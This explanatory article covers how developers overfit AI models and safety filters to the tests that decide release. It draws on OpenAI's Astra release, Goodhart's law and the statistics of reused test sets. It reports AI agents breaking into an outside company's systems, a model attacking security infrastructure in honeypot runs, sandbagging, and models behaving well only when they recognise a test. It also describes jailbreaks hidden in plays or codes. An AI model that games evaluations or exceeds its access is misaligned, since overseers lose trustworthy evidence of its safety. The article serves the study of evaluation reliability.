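# Overfitting AI models and safeguards to known safety tests that decide release

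## How safety tests came to decide the release of AI models

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples and, later, get good marks from graders. Because nobody programs the abilities individually, a developer cannot tell from the design whether a new model could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. The developer has to test the finished model, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that even testing sometimes fails to reveal such abilities.

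A release gate is a rule that lets a developer deploy a model, or deploy it without further safeguards, only if the model gets certain results on set tests. A safeguard is a measure against misuse or misbehaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or removing dangerous knowledge from it. Many gates rely on threshold evaluations, in which the developer compares test results with a preset level that triggers a decision. The suite is all the tests used for one release decision.

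By the spring of 2023, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed making such tests part of every major decision about training, deploying and securing a powerful model. OpenAI and Anthropic published policies along these lines in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

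Barnett and Thiergart reduce these policies to four steps. The developer lists the ways in which a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, tries to get the model to do them, and, if the model does, takes some action such as withholding the release. If the testers cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. This conclusion holds only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, and only if the testers drew out everything that the model can do.

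For a while, the case for releasing a model rested mostly on its low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes this as safety through incompetence, because a model that cannot pass a biology quiz will not help much with a bioweapon. But scores rose. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. Once a model has a dangerous capability, a developer that still wants to release it has to show that its safeguards work, so the release decision comes to depend on tests of those safeguards.

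### One release, from test result to decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

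Before deployment, OpenAI runs every covered model through a set of automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" chosen beforehand. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report follows, describing the routes to harm, the protections on each route, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

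GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, gives the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score on a known test can come from skill or from having seen the answers, and OpenAI, citing "contamination concerns", built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser). Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser, where it built an attack that ran commands on the host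 computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

After that finding, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened Astra's protections, tested them, and judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model on 3 September and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

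OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate protections for that level, which the framework itself did not do. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework. It paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. But *Path to Astra* gives no figure that the protections had to reach. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get round its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see an improvement but can't tell whether it was enough.

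Anthropic's gate also leaves room for judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, places the model at the company's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. It places the model below the threshold for novel weapons because it differed only modestly from an earlier model and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. The company released it with expanded biological safeguards. The blogger thezvi complained about a similar decision on a later Anthropic model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*: "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." Such judgement makes it harder to pass a gate by pushing up one number, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed line to check the result against, and the people judging still look at scores from the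 suite.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to Astra, after rating it Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, according to passages that thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What a suite measures

The Astra decision drew on tests of three different things: dangerous capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards.

Dangerous capability is what a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it do harm. ExploitBench measures this, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would. Refusals can hide this capability, since a model that declines to write an attack scores zero even if it could have written one. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings, and treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

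Shevlane and colleagues use the term alignment evaluations for tests of a model's propensity, meaning how it tends to behave when it has a choice. A common design is the honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave. OpenAI built one for Astra after AI agents working on a hacking test, ExploitGym, broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The evaluation used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

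It is harder to get assurance from a propensity test than from a capability test, because the claim covers every situation the model may meet. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it does not mind being shut down. That answer is little evidence of what the model would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

Safeguard strength is how well a model's protections hold against a person who wants to get past them. The 91.5% refusal rate measures this, and higher is better. The requests were jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse. Safeguard tests matter little for a model that can do no harm, but they matter a great deal for one like Astra. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misbehaved, and then requiring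 very strong controls and very strong evidence of good behaviour.

### Three routes to overfitting

A machine learning model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. A developer similarly overfits to a safety test suite when its changes improve the test results more than they reduce the underlying risk. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Better scores can also reflect a safer product, as when a new filter stops more of the test attacks and just as many more of the real ones.

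Test leakage, also called contamination, happens when test items or close copies of them reach the training data. Suppose a developer has a 200-question exam on laboratory work with a dangerous virus, and a rule that a model scoring 60% or more needs extra safeguards. The model knows enough to answer 40% of such questions. Somebody posts 80 of the questions online with their answers, the developer's software collects the page along with millions of others for training, and the model memorises it. The model now gets those 80 right plus 40% of the remaining 120, for a total of 128 out of 200, or 64%. The extra safeguards become compulsory, although the model would still score 40% on fresh questions.

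A developer can also train on the test distribution, meaning new examples built like the test items, without using the items themselves. For example, a honeypot suite might contain 50 scenarios in which an office assistant faces an impossible task and finds a file of passwords that would let it cheat. The model opens the file in 15 of them. The training team doesn't use those 50 scenarios but writes 5,000 others to the same plan, and rewards the model for leaving the file alone and reporting the problem. The model then passes all 50. It may have learned to respect limits on its access, or it may have learned only to leave password files alone and will still use a colleague's unlocked account in three cases out of ten. The suite would miss this because it has no scenarios like the unlocked account, which is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples in training.

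The last route is to tune a safeguard to the test suite, which does not require changing the model. Suppose a filter must stop 95% of 500 jailbreak prompts but stops only 420, or 84%. Engineers read the 80 that got through and find that 70 hide the request in either a scene from a play or a simple code. They add a rule for plays and a rule for that code, and the filter now stops 490, or 98%. It is no better at stopping requests hidden in other ways, such as in crossword clues.

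A held-out test is one that the developer keeps from the people and processes that train the model and tune its safeguards. It can expose all of these problems, but only if it differs from the known test in the right way. New questions of the same kind are enough to reveal leakage. In the password example they would reveal nothing, because the training scenarios were also new items of the same kind, and only a differently designed temptation would show the gap. Testing the filter requires attackers with other habits. OpenAI partly did this in Astra's fixed set of jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data.

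Errors in test scores can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. In the virus exam, where a lower score is safer, the leak raised the score and caused a false alarm. A developer could also lower the score by training the model to forget the particular facts that the 200 questions ask for, while leaving intact related knowledge that an attacker could use just as well. OpenAI's practice of testing a version that hardly ever refuses would not catch this, because the model would really not know those answers. The exam would then give false assurance, as does any method that raises a propensity or safeguard score without a matching fall in risk.

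| What the test measures | Reassuring score | What the developer's process does | Effect on the score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Low | Lets answers leak into the training data | Rises | False alarm |
| Dangerous capability | Low | Suppresses the ability on the test items and little else | Falls | False assurance |
| Propensity | High | Trains on scenarios built like the test | Rises | False assurance |
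| Strength of safeguards | High | Tunes a filter to the test attacks | Rises | False assurance |

The table has no row for training on the test distribution under dangerous capability because such training usually causes no error there. A model that practises on thousands of new hacking exercises will score higher on a hacking test and also be better at hacking.

A false alarm loses the developer time and customers, which gives it a commercial reason to look for leaks in its capability tests. It has no such reason to look for the errors in the other three rows, which all make release easier. But a developer that knows a test has leaked can also dismiss an accurate high score as a result of the leak. With Astra, the fresh set of V8 flaws ruled out that explanation.

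### Fitting by the developer and gaming by the model

In each of these cases the change came from the developer's process, not from a choice by the model. A model might also distort a test on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework defines sandbagging as a model's ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. Shevlane and colleagues discuss the related possibility that a model which understands its situation could deliberately behave well while under evaluation. Both behaviours depend on evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises, aloud or internally, that it is being tested. Overfitting by the developer does not require this awareness, and can occur even in a filter that only matches two patterns of text.

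The two problems need different remedies. A good held-out test exposes a filter with narrow rules, because the filter treats a new attack the same way whoever sends it. Such a test may not expose a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because the model may recognise the new test as well. The two problems occur together when the developer's own training taught the model to make this distinction, for instance when thousands of practice scenarios share some artificial feature with the honeypots that is absent from real use.

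Developers can overfit to safety tests without intending to. The engineers in the filter example were conscientiously fixing a weakness they had found. Shevlane and colleagues say a developer could deliberately train a model to pass an outside audit, which they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, but they also describe how a test set shared online can accidentally end up in the training data. They add that a weaker pressure remains even if developers never train on the tests. A developer that discards models that fail and keeps those that pass is selecting for whatever produces a pass, and over the years a whole field might settle on training methods that yield models which only appear safe.

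## Why tuning to a release test weakens it: the Goodhart arguments

In 1971 the British authorities lifted their long-standing limits on bank lending. One argument for the change came from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, national income and interest rates. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, but it broke down within a couple of years. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

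His own explanation, in *Whither Now?* (1997), was that the change of policy had altered the behaviour behind the statistics. Once the limits had gone, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher interest rates, and some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. Critics blamed loose monetary policy instead, but the old equations still predicted a narrower measure of money, which the Bank did not use as its main guide. Goodhart observed that the equations had also failed in most other developed countries, and had almost always failed most for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

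At a conference in Australia in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a joke that he called Goodhart's law: an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its common wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

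Strathern's version is more sweeping than Goodhart's, and neither gives a mechanism. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives one, using wedding rings as an example. Sales of rings predict births a year or so later, so a government that wants fewer births might restrict the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without them, or have children without marrying. Steele compares this with a similar but slightly more hopeful argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who allowed that a forecast can survive a change of policy if it accounts for how people will react. Likewise, how much a pass at a release gate shows about safety depends on how the developer reacts to the test.

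### Four ways for a score to come apart from safety

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the most widely used account of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and who permits everything that scores above a threshold on the proxy. A release gate works the same way, with safety as the goal and the test suite result as the proxy. The paper distinguishes four ways in which optimising the proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal.

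Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. An imperfect score reflects both real quality and noise, so choosing the highest score favours both. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, tests them on the same honeypots, and releases the one that misbehaves least. That version is probably safer than average, but it probably also got lucky. If luck varies as much between versions as real safety does, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this, but it is easy to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule to discount high scores, and a developer can also test the winner again on fresh scenarios.

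In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so measured wind speed stops predicting damage as it did before. Something similar could happen with honeypots. A developer may find that, among ordinary models, those that fall for fewer honeypots also behave better in real offices, and then keep selecting until it has a model that falls for none. That model may be exceptionally well behaved, or it may be able to tell a staged scenario from a real one, which hardly any of the earlier models could do. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is sharp. The developer could not predict it from data on middling models.

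The causal variant arises when somebody intervenes to raise the score instead of selecting for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and training against that grader then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful models give more warnings, so graders in a release test might tend to mark an answer as safe if it carries one. A developer that trains a model to add warnings will then raise its safety score while the model goes on giving the same dangerous instructions. The previous section's filter, with its special rule for plays, is another causal case. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the result need not be worse than before the intervention. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique may do them some good, but their marks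 on one exam will then predict their marks on another less well.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The reward at a release gate is permission to sell. Whether tuning counts as causal or adversarial Goodhart depends on who sets the gate. If a company sets its own gate and everyone involved wants a safe product, tuning is an honest mistake about cause and effect. If a law or a separate safety team sets the gate and a product team wants to launch quickly, the product team is in the position of the cobra breeders, even if nobody on it thinks of the work as cheating.

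In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart notes that authorities that set a target often want to show it has been met, and may hold back when they see someone manipulating the result. A regulator or internal safety group that has staked its reputation on a release test has the same reason not to examine a pass too closely.

These variants often occur together and can be hard to tell apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that applies the taxonomy to language model evaluation and safety, uses it to identify similarities between failures and does not claim that they share one settled cause.

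### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples illustrate how large the effect could be under simple assumptions. Nobody has measured them on a real suite.

Suppose there are ten ways to get dangerous help out of a model, such as asking in code or splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. Attackers use all ten equally often, and the safeguards fail 20% of the time on each. The release test covers four of the ten. The developer uses the results to cut failures on those four to 1%, but the other six stay at 20%. The measured failure rate is now 1%, while the true average across all ten is 12.4% ((4 × 1% + 6 × 20%) / 10).

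The product is safer, since failures have fallen from 20% to 12.4%. But that is less than a twofold improvement, while the suite shows a twentyfold one. Even the 12.4% figure is favourable, because it assumes that attackers don't change their habits. If they switch from the four protected routes to the other six, they succeed as often as before.

The example also assumes that tuning doesn't make the untested pathways worse. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that shifts effort from what its evaluators don't check to what they do. Engineers with a fixed budget might do the same. If failures on the six untested pathways rose to about 33% as a result, the average would be back at 20%, with no overall gain from the tuning, even though the failure rate on the suite would still be 1%.

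The other example concerns what can be inferred about a model from its passing the suite. Suppose a fifth of 1,000 candidate models are unsafe, and 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones pass. After the developer tunes its models to the suite, 80% of the unsafe ones pass.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models that pass (of 200) | 20 | 160 |
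| All models that pass | 780 | 920 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 2.6% | 17.4% |

In the example, a pass cut the chance that a model was unsafe from 20% to 2.6% before tuning, but only to 17.4% afterwards. The difference arises because the test's sensitivity, the share of unsafe models it catches, fell from 90% to 20%. The pass rate rose from 78% to 92%, which someone who saw only that figure might well take as good news. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes the general point that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of bad models than if it catches 99%.

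The table makes the harsh assumption that tuning made none of the unsafe models safe. Tuning got 140 more of them through the test. If it made half of those safe, 90 of the 920 passing models (9.8%) would be unsafe. For a pass to be as strong evidence of safety as it was before, tuning would have to make about 136 of the 140 safe. So even if tuning makes some models safe, a pass loses value whenever tuning gets noticeably more models through the test than it makes safe.

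### Why the test has to be able to fail

How often unsafe models pass depends on how the developer produced them as well as on the test, which creates an independence problem. A pass is strong evidence of safety only if the test could have failed independently of the training it checks.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, explains this with a simple example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims that its developers did not intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small adjustment to any misaligned model that fails the test will produce a misaligned model that passes.

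If the developer builds the test into training by penalising the model whenever it fails, the model will eventually pass. The author estimates that it will be aligned about 10% of the time, the same as with no test, because the easiest way for training to remove the penalty is to make the misalignment undetectable. The author admits that this part is a judgement about how training behaves, not a proof.

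The developer could instead keep the test until the end, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another idea picked at random. Of every 100 models, nine would be aligned and pass, and nine would be misaligned and pass. It follows from the set-up that a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that getting a pass takes between five and six attempts on average. The test and its error rates on untuned models are the same in both cases, but a model that passes is five times as likely to be aligned when the developer doesn't use the test in training.

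The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts the sentence on a poster round the corner, and whoever reads it looks up the translation on the way to him.

In practice, a developer's attempts are only partly independent, because developers look at which ideas scored well and try more like them. According to the post, this can also cause overfitting, but is much less of a problem than training on the test directly. The mathematics of reused test sets describes how quickly this kind of selection makes a test less informative, and game theory describes how developers and testers respond to each other. A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that a laboratory's ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. If they all share a flaw, the laboratory will keep producing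 models with that flaw until one happens to pass the test.

A test can also lack independence even if nobody has trained on it or looked at its results. If a team believes that attackers hide requests in plays and codes, it will train against those attacks and then test for the same ones. *Calibrating alignment evals* lists this shared bias among the reasons why high scores can mislead. Keeping the questions secret would not help, because the team would still leave out attacks it had not thought of.

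These arguments don't mean that a developer should never train on anything resembling a safety test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures do more good in training and others when held back for testing, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment afterwards. That seems right. A good set of jailbreaks, for example, can make the model safer or check whether it is safe, but training on it makes it a worse test, and reserving it for testing gives up the safety gain from training. Experiments are needed to find out how much a gain on a known test carries over to an unseen one, and Anthropic has run some.

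### If the test covers the danger

One reply to these arguments is that tuning to a test does no harm if the test covers the danger. If a developer brings all ten pathways down to 1%, its product fails 1% of the time, whether or not the engineers knew what was in the suite.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score M as the goal G plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to G when one keeps only the cases with ever higher M. If G and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and G varies more, G keeps rising as M does, which they call benign Goodhart. For example, if the two are uncorrelated and G has four times the variance of the discrepancy, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 of a point of G on average. But among the cases that clear a very high bar, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero, so the goal can keep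 improving while the score stops distinguishing good models from better ones. Their model also represents optimisation as selection, which fits a developer choosing among finished models better than one rewriting a filter against the test.

The reply works only if the suite covers nearly every serious route to harm, or if the fixes carry over to the routes it omits. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that current suites come close. They note that if a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from any such set. Evaluators also cannot test for threats they have not thought of.

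Wider test suites do help. In the first example, testing eight pathways instead of four would bring the true average down to 4.8%. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* also concludes that adding to the evaluation improves the outcome, though only while the agent cannot degrade the evaluation itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes gates on several dimensions, so that a system cannot make up for weak control with high accuracy, but a developer can still tune to each gate.

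The reply is most convincing for narrow dangers that somebody can list in full, such as a model reproducing any of a known set of dangerous recipes, and least convincing where an intelligent opponent can choose how to attack.

### If the threshold includes a margin

Another reply is that developers can set thresholds with a safety margin, as engineers do when they build bridges to carry more than the expected load. A developer that can tolerate a 10% failure rate could require a rate of 5% or lower on the test suite.

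A margin works if the gap between the score and the true value has a limit and the developer has some idea of what it is. Regressional Goodhart meets both conditions. If half of a model's lead is luck, the developer can demand twice the lead. The ten-pathway example meets neither. The failure rate on the tuned suite is 1%, well under a 5% threshold, but the true rate is 12.4%. Even if the safeguards never failed on the four tested pathways, the average across all ten would still be 12%, so no threshold on this suite could guarantee a true rate of 10% or less.

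Optimising a score can also make the real result worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy between score and goal follows a bell curve. When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible, the effect can become strong, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on how heavy the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the score remains useful. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, optimising the score becomes useless, and if that tail is heavier still, it does harm, because the highest scores increasingly come from the cases with the largest errors.

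Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case in which large discrepancies between the measure and the goal tend to occur where the goal is low. In one typical setting of this case, doubling an already high bar divides the expected value of the goal by about four. The equivalent for a release gate would be a group of candidate models in which training had fitted the top scorers most closely to the test and made them the least safe. Requiring a higher score would then select the worst candidates. Whether safety suites are like this is unknown, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

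Some companies' policies also rely on a different kind of margin, a "safety buffer" between the early warning signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself, which is supposed to leave time to act. Barnett and Thiergart consider the assumption of such a gap poorly supported, since the signs and the ability could appear together. They also give an example of how large measurement error can be before any tuning. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type. With better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A margin has to exceed errors like this one plus whatever error tuning adds.

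### If the alternative is no gate at all

The last reply is that a bad gate is better than none, even if all of this is true. In the second example, the tuned suite still stops 40 of the 200 unsafe models. Failing it is also still some evidence that a model is unsafe, because half of the models that fail are unsafe, compared with a fifth of all candidates. *Validating against a misalignment detector* makes a similar point with a more pessimistic example. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a test used only at the end raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 1% to about 2%.

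The reply holds only if the gate still separates safe models from unsafe ones to some extent. If unsafe models learned to pass 95% of the time, as safe ones do, a pass would carry no information and the tests would serve no purpose. People must also not rely on a pass more than it warrants. Without a gate, all 200 unsafe models are released, but the developer and its customers may be wary of every model. With the tuned gate, 160 are released, each with a certificate. If harm grows in proportion to the access people give a model, and the certificate leads them to give more than 25% extra, the gate does more harm than good. That is a small change in behaviour, roughly equivalent to a hospital letting a certified model act on its network five days a week instead of four.

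Finally, the gate must not replace something better. Barnett and Thiergart find evaluations quite useful, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, and a published result gives governments something concrete to act on. But they object to making evaluations the main way to ensure that an AI system is safe. Someone who accepts the last reply can agree with them and keep the gate, provided that a pass does not become the reason for dropping other precautions.

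## Mathematical models of published, secret and reused tests

When a developer tests a model, changes it in response to the score and tests it again on the same questions, each score reveals a little about those questions, even if nobody on the team has read them. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set and have worked out how fast it makes scores misleading. Game theory instead models a developer who knows or guesses what kinds of task the test contains and decides what to train for.

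### How quickly a reused test wears out

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the ideal as keeping the test set in a vault until the end. A test set used only once gives a clean measurement. If a filter blocks 90% of 4,000 randomly chosen attack prompts in such a test, its true block rate on prompts of that kind is very probably within about two points of 90%.

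If the developer fixes all the versions in advance, the margin of error grows slowly with the number tested. With n prompts and k versions, the chance that at least one measured rate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The growth is slow because k only multiplies the exponential, while n is in the exponent. With 4,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points for one version and 3.6 for a thousand.

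The formula assumes that the versions are independent of the test prompts, which stops being true once the developer designs a version after seeing earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this. A contestant has to guess n hidden yes-or-no labels and sees only a score for each attempt. The contestant submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that got more than half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. Each list kept is right slightly more than half the time by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. A contestant who fixed every list in advance could only pick the highest-scoring one.

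If someone submits 1,000 lists of random guesses to a test with 4,000 yes-or-no labels, then by a rough calculation the luckiest list would score about 52.6%. A majority vote of the lists that scored above 50% would score about 61%. Both would get 50% on new questions. With k submissions and n labels, the vote's error grows with √(k/n), whereas the error for choices fixed in advance grows with √(log k/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the vote's error by about ten and the margin of error for fixed choices by about 1.3. When Blum and Hardt simulated this voting attack on 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which set the public score, the resulting list did far better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the rest.

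Developers can inflate their own test scores without meaning to, through a routine that looks like good practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. They assigned the labels at random, so nothing could predict them. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated the same way in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. An engineer who tries thousands of small filter rules one at a time, and keeps those that help on the held-out prompts, is doing much the same.

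### Giving the developer less to learn from

Both 2015 papers propose remedies that limit what each answer reveals. In Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, a program sits between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold T, adjusted by random noise, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already had, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

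The number of held-out examples that this requires grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. For m questions, a budget B, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β, it is of the order of B·ln(m/β)/τ², or roughly √B·ln(m/β)/τ² for large budgets. An analyst can therefore ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the constants are so large that for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out examples.

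Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use. In their own experiment they set T to 0.04 and τ to 0.01, lower than the proof needs, and kept the 10,000 held-out examples. Thresholdout then reported an accuracy close to 50% for the worthless classifier, within the 0.04 that the threshold permits. In a second run they made 20 of the attributes informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

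The Ladder is simpler and suits a public ranking. The organiser keeps each contestant's best score. If a new submission beats it by more than a set step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser republishes the old score, and the contestant learns only that the change was not a clear improvement. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n labels, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant chooses the submissions. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, their bound is about 25 points, which is hardly useful.

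Blum and Hardt's simulation gave more encouraging results. It used a version of the Ladder that publishes a score only if it beats the last published score by more than one standard error of the difference. Under the voting attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance alone would produce among k random lists. Each new record is harder to beat by chance, so a contestant who is only guessing sets about log k records and learns little from them. The rule does almost no harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, the ranking barely changed.

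The protection weakens if one contestant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory where five teams tune against the same test and share their results is, in effect, one contestant with five accounts.

A release gate could reveal even less by announcing only a pass or a fail. Dwork and colleagues analyse this case too, by counting the possible histories of answers. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret prompts, tells the developer only whether each version passed, and replaces the prompts at the third failure. Before the twentieth version, the developer has received 19 answers with at most two failures, so there are 191 possible histories. Each history determines the developer's next version, so the ordinary formula applies, and the chance that the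 version's measured rate is wrong by ten points or more is at most about 0.009%. Multiplying by 191 gives an overall chance of less than 2%. Without a limit on failures there would be 524,288 possible histories, and the same calculation would give no guarantee.

### What competitions and rebuilt tests found

The theorems describe the worst case, and overfitting has been milder in practice. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, ranks contestants publicly on one part of the hidden data throughout a contest and uses another part once, to decide the final order. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

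In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images as on the old ones, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), whose authors were "deeply surprised" that so much reuse had done so little damage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined software that repeatedly adjusts a model's settings and checks them against the same data. About 60% of the runs showed no harm from this, but the rest did.

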